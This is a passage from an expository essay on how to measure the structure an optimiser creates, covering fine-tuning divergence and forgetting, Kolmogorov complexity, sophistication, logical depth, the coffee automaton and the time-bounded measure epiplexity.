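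Divergence is less reliably linked to forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across all their models, methods and tasks. In one Qwen model, reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game produced a divergence of 34.9 but lowered performance on other tasks by only 0.9 percentage points. Supervised training of the same model on general knowledge produced a divergence of 3.0 and lowered performance by 14 points.

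That second result is hard to reconcile with the theory. The training examples were the base model's own correct answers, which are samples from p\*, so they had no excess, yet the model forgot a great deal. The training itself may have caused this, because a model that sees only a handful of answers to each question can fit them too closely and end up with a distribution other than p\*.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) provides some evidence that training settings matter this much. Joshi and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning with smaller adjustments at each step and fewer examples per adjustment. On a tool-use task, the model gained 1.03 percentage points less new skill but kept 9.27 points more of its old skills. In one of the settings Chen and colleagues studied, the gentler training matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially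 no forgetting. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model can learn without forgetting even if it doesn't learn from its own answers. Their result is compatible with the role of divergence if the gentler training also kept the model closer to its base.

A model that learns from its own answers can still change more than its objective requires. Wang and colleagues studied a method in which a model generates answers and is then trained to bring each word closer to what a "teacher" would choose. The teacher is a copy of the model that has seen extra information, such as a solution. The researchers prove that this generally produces excess divergence, because the teacher may favour one line of reasoning or format when others would succeed equally often. They then trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. The method scored 56% on mathematics after the first stage,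 compared with 45% for reinforcement learning, but fell to 34% by the end. Reinforcement learning finished above the base model in every category. These results fit the theory, although Wang and colleagues measured drift in the models' weights and in the similarity of their responses, not the excess in bits.

Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget badly. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on five recent tasks that combine images and text. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, average accuracy was 59% right after each task but 48% after all five. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 63% to 40%. Luo and colleagues argue that we should measure divergence on the old tasks, and that divergence on the new task is a good substitute only when the tasks are similar. They prove that a small divergence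 on an old task limits how much performance the model can lose on it.

However, a model can diverge a lot from its base on old tasks without losing much of its ability. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) measured divergence on tests of old skills and found that a model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from its base than a supervised one, yet had kept more of its abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that the researchers had identified as important in the base model, compared with 52% for the supervised model. They tested only one 3-billion-parameter model, and the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model instead of the base. Even so, the result suggests that the amount of change matters less than where in the network it happens.

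*RL's Razor* makes a good case that changes that the objective didn't require can have large effects elsewhere. Its "empirical forgetting law" now looks more like a tendency, which is strongest among models trained on the same task.

### Change without organisation

The main objection to using excess divergence as a measure of complexity is that case B scores highest, even though its last 900 bits are copied coin tosses with no organisation. If we replaced them with 900 zeros, or with a short working program, the excess would still be 900 bits. KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, so swapping orderly strings for disorderly ones among those that begin with 100 ones would not change the score.

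The measure also gives a lower score to a process whose outputs vary. Suppose a process writes a different working program on every run, chosen with equal probability from 2⁶⁰⁰ programs that fit in the 900 places. Its excess is 900 − 600 = 300 bits, a third of the score for case B, even though every output is organised.

The 900 bits in case B must be stored somewhere if the process is to reproduce them on every run, which is an argument for the high score. But this doesn't make the bits organised or show that the optimiser supplied them. If they were already in the starting state, a run without selection would produce them too, and using that run as the baseline would reduce the excess in case B from 900 bits to zero.

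Forgetting raises the same difficulty. A model that loses its ability to program while learning chemistry may have a large excess, but much of that change could be the loss of structure. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model in which every training example is correct, but the examples also share arbitrary preferences of style. Fitting those preferences is unnecessary and can disrupt earlier learning, but the resulting change needn't contain any organisation.

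The measure can also miss structure. Suppose that almost every network able to play chess at AlphaZero's level represents king safety. Those representations would be common under p\*, so learning them would add almost nothing to the excess, even though king safety is not part of the objective.

An optimiser can't reliably produce structure that is rare among equally successful outcomes without a large excess. If a kind of structure has probability f under p\*, a process that produces it on every run must have an excess of at least log₂(1/f) bits, which is about 20 bits when f is one in a million. But a process can have 20 bits of excess without producing any structure, for example by fixing the results of 20 coin tosses.

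## Can a short optimisation program create complexity at all?

Unlike excess divergence, Kolmogorov complexity depends on what an output contains, because it is the length of the shortest program that produces that output. But if a short optimisation program runs for years without outside input, its output will have almost no more Kolmogorov complexity than the program had at the start.

### A bound on the output

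Suppose an optimiser runs on a computer. Let A be the optimisation program, f the program that computes the objective, d any data it receives, s the random bits it uses, and t the number of steps before we stop it. Let x be its state at that point. We can always print x with a program that contains A, f, d, s and the number t, runs A for t steps and prints the result. The shortest program for x can't be longer than this one, so

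K(x) ≤ K(A) + K(f) + K(d) + K(s) + log₂ t + c

The constant c covers the instructions for putting the parts together and doesn't depend on the optimiser. The number t also needs a few extra bits to mark where it ends. If the optimiser stops by itself, we can leave t out.

Running time contributes very little. A process that had taken a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶ steps, and the logarithm of that is 88 bits.

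We can't drop the logarithm altogether. A very short program can list every string of 1,000 bits in order, so the whole list is simple even though nearly all the strings in it are complex. But to get a particular string, we have to know when to stop the program, and specifying that takes about 1,000 bits for a typical string.

In the toy process, the 900 bits in case A come from fresh random bits on every run, while those in case B must have been in the program or its data from the start. Ten outputs together therefore need about 9,000 bits in case A but 900 in case B. In case C they need 1,280 bits plus the generator.

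Similarly, in Shannon's theory, applying a fixed function g to a random variable X can't increase its entropy. H(g(X)) ≤ H(X) because g can merge two outcomes into one but can't split one into two. An optimiser that also uses random bits can increase the entropy by at most the entropy of those bits.

A related result, the data-processing inequality, concerns what an optimiser can learn about the world. Let W be something unknown, X some data about it, and Y whatever the optimiser makes from X. The mutual information I(W;X) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the entropy of W. We can count what X and Y together reveal about W in either order:

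I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

Given X, the only new information in Y is the optimiser's own randomness, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X). For example, no amount of chess self-play will reveal the order of a pack of cards shuffled in another room.

### Simple objectives have simple optima

Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, derives a bound that doesn't depend on how the optimiser works. Suppose we have a finite set of candidates, such as all strings of n bits. A program can list them all, compute each one's score, sort them from best to worst and print the one in position r. If 𝒳 is the set and x_r the candidate in position r, then

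K(x_r|n) ≤ K(𝒳|n) + K(f) + K(r|n) + c

where K(·|n) is the length of the shortest program that receives n as input. For the best candidate, r = 1 costs almost nothing. If the set and the objective are both simple, the optimum must be simple too, even if a very elaborate optimiser found it. The string of all 1s, which had the most functional information when the function was the number of 1s, is an example. The worst candidate must also be simple, since its position is just the size of the set.

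The same reasoning implies, oddly, that the objective of winning at chess requires hardly any complexity and no concept of king safety. A short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. The search would take far too long to be practical, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time.

An optimiser's output can still be complex in several ways under Dingle's result. One is that many candidates may tie. In the toy process, 2⁹⁰⁰ strings share the top score. Dingle breaks ties by position in the original list, which would make the optimum 100 ones followed by 900 zeros, but giving the position of a typical tied string takes about 900 bits. So a simple objective has at least one simple optimum, but a process may still settle on a complex one.

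The objective may also be complex. Dingle mentions the assignment problem, which matches n people to n jobs using a table of how well each person suits each job. With 100 people, the table has 10,000 entries, and if they are arbitrary, so is the objective. The solution is only an ordering of 100 jobs, which takes at most 525 bits to specify, but the theorem does not rule out a solution that needs nearly all 525.

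Finally, an optimum with a short program needn't look simple, because it could be pseudorandom. Dingle thinks this is unlikely for the objectives common in physics, because they can't usually carry out arbitrary computations, though he makes an exception for chaotic systems.

Dingle also uses the bound to suggest why one structure often suits several purposes. In simplified models of proteins on a grid, the regular folds tend to be the most stable when heated, the fastest to form and the most robust to mutation. If two objectives are simple, their optima both come from the small set of simple candidates, so they are much more likely to coincide than two candidates drawn from the whole set. Optimising for one objective may therefore produce something useful for others, but this argument is only a rough guide. Dingle's estimate treats every simple candidate as equally likely to be the optimum,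 and he points out that reversing the sign of an objective turns its best candidate into its worst.

### AlphaZero and natural selection

We can now explain why AlphaZero seems to have learned almost nothing. Suppose that the rules of chess, the learning algorithm and the arithmetic software fill one megabyte, which is probably generous, and that all the random numbers came from a pseudorandom generator with a 64-bit seed. Specifying the number of games, 44 million, takes about 25 bits. The 90 megabytes of trained weights then have a Kolmogorov complexity of at most a little more than one megabyte, because the program, the seed and the number of games are enough to repeat the training and get the same weights. The bound after 44 million games is only about 25 bits higher than the bound after one.

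Physical randomness would raise the bound but wouldn't do much to explain what AlphaZero learned. If each game used just 20 truly random bits, the games would supply 880 million bits in total, more than the 717 million bits in the weights, so the bound would allow the weights to be almost incompressible. But random starting weights are almost incompressible too, and we wouldn't call them knowledge of chess. The bound implies that everything in the trained weights comes from a short program or from chance, and neither seems to be what we mean when we say that AlphaZero discovered something.

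Finzi and colleagues conclude that what AlphaZero produced was not information in Shannon's or Kolmogorov's sense. They attribute this to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. For such an observer, having the program is as good as having the result. Their argument also applies to mathematics, since a short program can list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms.

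Unlike AlphaZero, natural selection keeps receiving new inputs. The bound for a genome has to include every relevant mutation and everything in the environment that affected which organisms survived. In a genome of a billion letters, it takes about 30 bits to specify where a mutation occurred and 1.6 bits to specify which of the three other letters replaced the original. A random mutation can therefore add about 31 bits to the shortest description of the genome. After a few billion years, the bound is too high to rule out anything of interest.

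Most of those bits would accumulate without selection. A lineage in which every mutant survived equally well would also collect mutations, and its genome would become no easier to compress. If one of 1,000 offspring survives, identifying it from a list of all their genomes takes only 10 bits.

The environment is a more interesting source. It can make the objective itself complex, as the table does in the assignment problem. An animal's camouflage may depend on the colours of the local rocks, and its immune system on the local parasites, so its genome can gain information that isn't in the laws of chemistry. But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish bits that match the environment from bits that match nothing.

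### Leaving out the random detail

Kolmogorov himself had an idea for separating structure from noise, which later became known as sophistication. It splits the description of a string in two. One part describes a set S that contains the string, and the other says which member of S the string is. We want a set in which the string is a typical member, meaning that even someone who knows S needs about log₂|S| bits to pick the string out. In one version of the definition, the sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program that lists such a set:

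soph(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(x|S) ≥ log₂|S| − c }

where c is a small allowance.

A random string has sophistication close to zero because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length, and that set takes very few bits to describe. A string of all 1s also has sophistication close to zero, because we can choose the set that contains only that string. In the toy process, the output of case A and a single output of case B are both typical of the set of strings that begin with 100 ones. For case C, we can use the set of all strings that the generator could have produced, which we can describe with the generator's own short program. All three cases have low sophistication, so the measure does ignore noise.

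Sophistication is also low for nearly everything that a short program could produce. If the program is deterministic, its output x has low Kolmogorov complexity, so the set containing only x has a short description. If the program uses random bits, Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette show that the sophistication of x is still almost certainly low. Suppose we group all of the program's possible outputs by probability, and let S be the group that contains x. Describing S takes the program plus roughly log n bits to identify the group, where n is the length of the output. With overwhelming probability, x is a typical member of S. The sophistication of AlphaZero's weights is therefore almost certainly not much more than the length of its training program, even if all the random numbers used in training were truly random.

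Effective complexity, proposed by the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, has a similar purpose. They define it as the length of a highly compressed description of an entity's regularities. Marcolli notes in *Notions of Complexity and Information* that a completely random sequence has maximal Kolmogorov complexity but zero effective complexity, because it has no regularities to describe.

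The definition of effective complexity depends on separating regularities from features that we treat as random or incidental. If the shortest two-part description determines that separation, effective complexity stays low for anything a short program can output, for the same reasons that sophistication does. If an observer chooses it instead, the measure can be higher, but two observers may get different answers.

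A string of n bits can have a sophistication of nearly n, though the only known way to construct one is artificial. But we could never prove that a particular string had a very high sophistication, because of Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem. For any formal system of mathematics that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that no proof in the system can show that a specific string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L.

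The proof uses a hypothetical program that searches through every possible proof in order until it finds one showing that some string has complexity above L, then prints that string. The program needs to contain only the rules of the formal system and the number L, so its length is about log₂ L plus a constant. If L is large enough, the program is shorter than L bits, but it prints a string that supposedly has no program that short. This is a contradiction, so no such proof can exist.

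Sophistication can exceed Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, so the same limit applies to it. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models hold terabytes. Most long strings are complex, but we can't prove that a particular one is.

Sophistication is also harder to approximate than Kolmogorov complexity, for which a better compressor gives a better upper bound. We would have to search simultaneously for the best set and for the shortest way to pick out the string within it. A small change in the allowance c can also make sophistication drop from nearly n to almost zero, although adding c to the score can correct for this.

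### Counting the running time

If a short program can produce AlphaZero's weights, perhaps we should measure how long it takes to run. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed such a measure, called logical depth, which is the running time of the near-shortest programs that output a string. It considers near-shortest programs because a program a few bits longer than the shortest one might run enormously faster. A significance parameter, s, sets how many extra bits are allowed.

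A string of a thousand 0s is shallow, because its short program finishes almost immediately. A random string is shallow too, since its shortest program just contains the string and prints it. A table showing who would win from each of a million chess positions if both sides played perfectly is probably very deep. A short program could compute the table by searching every continuation, but this would take an extremely long time. A fast program could contain the table, but it would be far longer. The table would be shallow only if there were a shortcut that nobody has found.

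Under Bennett's slow-growth law, a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability (*what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself*, 2012).

The deterministic part follows fairly easily from Bennett's version of the definition, which disregards any program that could be shortened by s bits or more. Suppose a string is shallow, so some fast program outputs it and can't be shortened much. If a short, fast process turns this string into another, attaching the process to the end of the program gives a fast program for the new string. This combined program can't be shortened much more than the original could, so the new string is also shallow, with a small loss in the significance parameter.

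Bennett uses the law to explain why a bottle of sterile nutrient doesn't turn into bacteria. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't forbid it, because the change would reduce the bottle's free energy, and the reverse change is far less probable. The obstacle seems to be a lack of time, because complexity can increase slowly, as it did over the geological time life took to appear, but not overnight. A single bacterium can quickly fill the bottle with descendants, but Bennett thinks the full bottle is only slightly more complex than the first bacterium.

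AlphaZero's training took hours on a large number of specialised processors, and we don't know of any other short program that gives the same weights faster. Logical depth might therefore record the effect of training, unlike the earlier measures in this section. In the toy process, however, it is low for all three cases:

| Measure, for one typical output | Case A: fresh random bits | Case B: same bits every run | Case C: pseudorandom bits |
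|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | About 900 bits | About 900 bits | About 128 bits, plus the generator |
| Sophistication | A small constant | A small constant | At most about the length of the generator |
| Logical depth | About the time needed to print the string | About the time needed to print the string | At most about the time needed to run the generator once |

Case C is shallow because a pseudorandom generator is designed to be fast. If we put the seed through a scrambling function a trillion times before using it, and there were no shortcut, Case C would be much deeper, but the output would still look like 900 coin tosses.

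The main weakness of logical depth is that it measures how long the computation took, not how much structure resulted. If training continued for a year after the network stopped improving, the weights might become deeper without containing anything new about chess. Conversely, Aaronson and his co-authors object that short programs can quickly generate very intricate patterns, as in Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. They also knew of no efficient way to estimate depth, even roughly.

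### Blurring the picture

The remaining approach is to decide in advance which details don't matter, remove them and compress what is left. The best-known attempt is the 2014 coffee automaton of Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette. It began with a question Carroll had asked at a conference. As Aaronson reports it in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Carroll asked why "complexity" seems to increase and then fall again, even though entropy in a closed system keeps increasing. When you pour cream into coffee, the swirls that form are harder to describe than the separate layers at the start or the uniform mixture at the end.

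The automaton is a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each step swaps the contents of two neighbouring cells that differ. In the non-interacting version, every particle of cream moves at random, and any number can share a cell.

To measure what they called apparent complexity, the researchers replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it. They then rounded the averages to three levels (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream) and compressed the resulting image with gzip, a file-compression program. They used the size of the compressed file as their estimate of complexity, and the compressed size of the original, unblurred image as their estimate of entropy.

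Entropy rose in both versions. Apparent complexity rose and then fell, as hoped. Its peak was roughly proportional to the width of the grid, and the time to reach that peak was roughly proportional to the number of cells. Other compression programs gave similar curves.

However, part of the rise came from the rounding. If the cup shades smoothly from white to black, some row's average will lie right on the border between two levels. Tiny random differences will then push some of its cells up and others down, and gzip has to record a jagged line that the rounding created.

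Aaronson and his co-authors tried to correct for this by using seven levels and by changing any cell within one level of the most common value in its row to that value. The hump flattened in the non-interacting version but remained in the interacting one. They also proved that the non-interacting version never becomes complex. The expected amount of cream in a square depends only on its height and the time. If the squares are large enough, all of them are very likely to be close to that expectation. Anyone who knows the width of the grid, n, and the number of steps, t, can then work out the whole blurred image, so its complexity is at most

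log₂ n + log₂ t + c

This is the earlier bound again, without the cost of the random bits, because the blurring has removed them.

A few days after the paper appeared, the probability theorist Brent Werness found a serious error in its result for the interacting version. A 2009 theorem by Thomas Liggett implies that this version never becomes complex either. In an update, Aaronson said that the remaining hump was probably due to the same rounding effect, which the correction had only partly removed. He took responsibility for missing it but still defended the general idea and the measure. The researchers planned to replace the paper, but the listing for Aaronson's preprint shows only the original version, from 27 May 2014.

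A more recent study, Ruijgrok's *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions* (2026), does find a rise and fall, though of a different kind. Ruijgrok simulated a one-dimensional cup, averaged 20 runs, rounded the result to 12 shades, and counted the blocks of identical shade from top to bottom. The count rose from 2 to 12, then fell to 1. Averaging over runs and along the cup should greatly reduce the jagged borders, but it also leaves only a smooth gradient, and the count can't exceed 12 as long as the shades stay in order. Ruijgrok takes this as a success for apparent complexity. The result matches the intuition that a gradient is harder to describe than two plain layers, but it isn't evidence that cream forms complicated shapes.

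Aaronson suggested that a better model might have a tendril of cream whose tip wanders at random through the coffee, leaving a trail. In the comments on his post, he and Carroll also liked the Ising model, a simplified magnet that forms patches of every size at a critical temperature. Both models would probably have high apparent complexity. But the shapes of the tendrils and patches would come from chance, and neither system optimises for complicated shapes.

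Blurring therefore removes only the noise that is finer than the blur. If we average the toy strings in blocks of 100 bits and round to three levels, all three cases almost always give one high block followed by nine medium ones, which takes only a few bits to describe. But if a coin toss made each of the nine later blocks in case A entirely 0s or entirely 1s, the results of those tosses would remain after the blurring. They would add to the apparent complexity as if they were structure, even though they are just as random as the original 900.

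## What changes when the observer has limited computing power?

Someone with AlphaZero's training program and unlimited computing power doesn't need the trained weights, because they could recreate them, but someone with the same program and only a laptop would find the weights very useful. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is the same for both people. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), which depends on how much computing the observer can do.

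### Descriptions with a time limit

Epiplexity comes from a two-part description of some data. The first part is a program that gives a probability to every possible outcome. The second part uses those probabilities to encode the outcome that actually occurred, which takes log₂(1/P(x)) bits for an outcome x. A longer program may predict better and so shorten the second part. The best program, P\*, is the one that minimises the expected total

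|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among all programs that run within a time limit T. Here |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the data, and E is an average over everything the data might turn out to be. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and time-bounded entropy is the expected length of the second part:

S_T(X) = |P\*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)]

Epiplexity is the number of bits needed to describe the patterns the observer can use, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable. A thousand coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about 1,000 bits but very little epiplexity, because a program that treats every string as equally likely is very short. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

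To qualify, a program must be able to draw random samples from its distribution and compute the probability of any given string, both within the time limit. In case C of the toy process, sampling is easy because the program can pick a seed and run the generator. Computing a string's probability seems to require trying up to 2¹²⁸ seeds to see whether any of them produces the string. Putting a time limit on Kolmogorov complexity isn't enough, because any particular output of case C has a short, fast program that contains the right seed, even though the observer has no practical way to find that seed.

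Adding a time limit doesn't make sophistication a useful measure either. Finzi and colleagues show that the same short program, an interpreter that stops when its time runs out, could then serve as the structural part of every string's description, so no string would have more than a small constant amount of sophistication.

### How a computation can add information

For an observer with unlimited computing power, applying a function to some data adds at most the length of the function's program to the data's description. With a time limit, the function can add more. Suppose we can predict the input of a one-to-one function and want to predict its output. We could take a possible output, run the function backwards, and look up the probability of the input. If a short, fast program can run the function backwards, the total description barely grows. If not, we have to look for patterns in the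 output itself. The entropy rises if we find none, and the epiplexity rises if we find many that take a long program to state.

Pseudorandom generators are the extreme case. Let a generator stretch k random bits into n bits, and let ε be the greatest advantage that any polynomial-time algorithm has in telling the result from truly random bits. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) For observers limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

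n − 2 − nε < H(output) ≤ n + c and S(output) ≤ c + nε

where c is a small constant. Since ε is negligible, the output has almost the maximum possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though only k random bits went in.

The proof turns any good predictor into a test for randomness. Suppose a fast program gave typical outputs of the generator a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), which is 2^t times the chance level. Probabilities add up to 1, so the program could do this for at most 2^(n−t) strings, or a fraction 2^−t of all strings. A random string would therefore rarely get such a high probability. Checking the probabilities would then distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. So no fast program can predict the outputs much better than chance. Treating all strings as equally likely already gives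 a total of about n bits, and a longer program would not save enough bits to offset its extra length.

In the toy process, this theorem removes the difference between cases A and C. The table gives the scores for a collection of 1,000 runs.

| Observer and quantity | Case A: fresh random bits | Case B: same bits every run | Case C: pseudorandom bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited computing: epiplexity | A small constant | About 900 bits | A small constant |
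| Limited computing: time-bounded entropy | 900,000 bits | 0 bits | About 900,000 bits |
| Unlimited computing: length of best program | A small constant | About 900 bits | About the length of the generator |
| Unlimited computing: remaining entropy | 900,000 bits | 0 bits | 128,000 bits |

The results for cases A and C match what an observer with ordinary computing power would experience. Excess divergence measured 772 bits of change in case C that no such observer could detect, whereas case C's epiplexity is almost zero.

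Case B is less satisfactory because its score of 900 bits assumes that the observer predicts each run separately. Storing the 900 values in the program then adds 900 bits once and saves 900 bits on every run. But the definition also permits programs that look back at earlier runs. One such program treats the first run as 900 coin tosses and predicts that every later run will copy it. The total is still about 900 bits, but almost all of it now counts as entropy, and the epiplexity is tiny. The two totals differ only by a small constant, so which program has the smaller total depends on details of the programming language.

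### How much epiplexity can there be?

Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as the data get longer, but they can guarantee only logarithmic growth. For a billion bits of data, that would be on the order of 30 bits. They acknowledge that this is very modest compared with their estimates for real data.

The proof uses pairs of strings, in which the first is random and the second is a scrambled version of it that depends on a secret key. A program that contains the key can compute the second string from the first. Without the key, the second string looks random, and no fast program can work out the key from the data. The best program therefore has to be fairly long. Proving this requires ruling out every shorter program, and the usual cryptographic assumption is only strong enough to rule out those of logarithmic length. A stronger assumption would give a larger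 guarantee.

The proof shows that a suitable key exists without identifying one. The key is also "structure" only in a loose sense. It is as arbitrary as the copied coin tosses in case B, and it counts towards epiplexity only because nobody can predict the data without it.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. The size of a network's stored weights would overstate what the network had learned, for the same reason that file size did with AlphaZero. The researchers therefore describe the training that produced the weights, in one of two ways.

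The simpler method is prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the network's probabilities to encode the first batch of data, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their networks on that batch in exactly the same way, so the networks stay identical, and they use the updated networks for the next batch. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. To estimate how many bits describe the network alone, we subtract the number that the trained network would have needed to encode the same data. If Z_i is batch i, P_i is the network just before training on it, and P_M is the final network, then

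|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)]

The first term is the network's loss, the usual measure of its prediction error. On a graph of loss against the amount of training data, the estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 bits per symbol over the first million symbols, then stays at 3 bits for another nine million. The full message takes 31 million bits. Encoding the same data with the final network would take 30 million bits, so the estimate for the network is the difference, one million bits.

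The difference between the two code lengths is a rough estimate, not a bound. Each length is only an upper limit on the shortest possible description, so the difference could be too high or too low. A program of the estimated length also might not run within the time limit.

Requential coding avoids both problems by describing a trained network without describing the real data. It uses two networks, a teacher that trains on the real data and a student that learns from the teacher. Each step works as follows:

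1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
2. The sender chooses a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits only the number of that candidate.
4. The receiver, who has an identical copy of the student, regenerates the batch. Both copies of the student then train on it.

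Sending the candidate's number takes roughly D(teacher‖student) bits, the KL divergence between the two networks at that step. If the networks agree, the first candidate is suitable and the message takes almost no bits. The receiver never needs the teacher. The estimate of epiplexity is the sum of the KL divergences over all training steps.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected length of each message is at most D + 2 log₂(1 + D) + 5.21 bits, where D is the divergence. The extra terms hardly matter when the batches are large. Sending a message could be extremely slow, because the sender may have to search about 2^D candidates, but we can find its length without sending it, by training the student on samples from the teacher and adding up the divergences. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2.33 times as much computing as an ordinary training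 run. They report code lengths near 1 bit per weight for language models whose size and training data make the best use of a given amount of computing.

With either method, the researchers try networks of different sizes, trained for different lengths of time, and keep the one that gives the shortest total description within the time limit. The limit covers both reproducing the training and using the trained network to encode the data.

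Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate was usually several times larger than the requential one. They explain this by showing that the prequential method is roughly equivalent to requential coding with a teacher that has already finished learning. Each message then has to cover the whole gap between the student and the finished teacher, which takes more bits than covering the gap to a teacher only slightly ahead. The two methods mostly ranked similar datasets in the same order, though they warn that this may not always happen. For now, it is safer to use epiplexity to compare datasets than to report it as an absolute number of bits.

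### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule is a table with eight entries, one for each combination of three values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The programs for any two rules can be written to differ in at most eight bits.

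Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the final row from the starting row, and used requential coding to estimate the two quantities.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | Close to the maximum | Close to zero |
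| 54 | Complex patterns | Medium | High |

With rule 15, the network's loss quickly reached its lowest level. With rule 30 it never improved, and with rule 54 it fell slowly throughout training. The programs for the three rules are almost the same length and do the same amount of work, so neither Kolmogorov complexity nor running time would explain these differences.

However, a hand-written program could predict any of these rules perfectly by running it for 48 steps. That takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 table look-ups, far less work than even a small transformer does. By the formal definition, all three rules therefore have almost no epiplexity and no time-bounded entropy for an observer with this much computing power. The transformers did badly on rule 30 because they couldn't represent such a program, or because training didn't find it. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one architecture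 and one learning method as a possible source of error, but expect such errors to make little difference in most cases. In this experiment, this reliance accounts for the whole result. They measured how much a transformer can learn from examples, which is worth knowing but isn't the quantity they defined.

The Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, is less open to this objection. Finzi and colleagues trained a network to predict the system's state so far ahead that small differences at the start would have grown about ten trillionfold. They recorded the starting state to only 10 bits of precision, so no amount of computing could have recovered the later state. Giving the network the starting state barely changed its loss or its estimated epiplexity. The network still learned roughly which states the system visits most often. These states form a well-known butterfly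 shape, which is hard to foresee from the short equations without long simulations.

### Predicting can be harder than generating

Finzi and colleagues use an example adapted from a talk by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever to explain how a network might learn more than the program that generated its data contains. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then write clues to fit, but a reader who wants to predict the name in the last chapter has to work it out from the clues. The researchers tested the idea with two tasks in which the network has to infer something hidden.

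In the first task, rule 30 ran for four steps on 32 cells, and the network had to predict the final row with up to five cells of the starting row hidden. Hiding h cells leaves 2^h possible starting rows, and the network's loss eventually settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum. The computing needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with h, which suggests that the network was in effect trying every possible starting row. Hiding cells also raised the estimated epiplexity.

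The second task used sequences of eight symbols in which the probability of each symbol depended on the one before it. The network received a table of these probabilities with none, some or all of its columns missing, followed by a sequence generated from the full table. It could read the probabilities in the columns it was given, but had to estimate the rest from the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when only some columns were missing and the network had to do both. The loss matched the theoretical loss for a combination of the two strategies.

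Gradient descent produced a mechanism for estimating probabilities because it helped with prediction, although neither the objective nor the program that generated those sequences contained one. We would like to measure this kind of surplus, and this example is small enough to study in detail.

Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length, even for an observer with more time than the program took. They haven't proved this. Their theorem about pseudorandom generators concerns entropy, so the claim that a short computation can create structure rests mainly on experiments.

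### More computing can lower the score

Finzi and colleagues argue that, under assumptions that usually hold for neural networks, a larger computing budget should raise epiplexity and lower time-bounded entropy. The cellular automaton Rule 54 is an exception.

The test ran the rule for 64 steps and compared two ways of predicting the last row. One set of networks predicted it directly. Another set, called looped, predicted every fourth row on the way to the last. With a small computing budget, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the looped networks suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Networks that predicted fewer intermediate rows did not have this advantage.

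The proposed explanation is that networks with little computing power learn about gliders, small patterns that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide. A network with more computing power can apply the rule repeatedly, so it doesn't need this knowledge. The scores fit this explanation, but confirming that the networks had learned about gliders would require examining the networks themselves.

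If the explanation is right, a low score could mean either that the observer has too little computing power to find the patterns, or that it has so much that the patterns are no longer useful.

Epiplexity also depends on how much data the observer has to describe, because a longer program is more worthwhile when it has more data to predict. In a model that Finzi and colleagues base on published results for language models, giving an observer with unlimited computing power ten times as much text raises epiplexity about fivefold. To say how much structure an optimiser produced, we would have to state the observer's computing budget, the number of outputs and the type of predictor.

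### Chess, and what counts as useful structure

Finzi and colleagues extend their argument to AlphaZero by comparing it with minimax, the exhaustive search that would let a short program play chess perfectly. Minimax's running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, whereas AlphaZero's network plays extremely well with far less computation. They conclude that the computation done in training produced the information in the network's weights. For an observer who could run minimax to the end, the best strategy would contain very little information.

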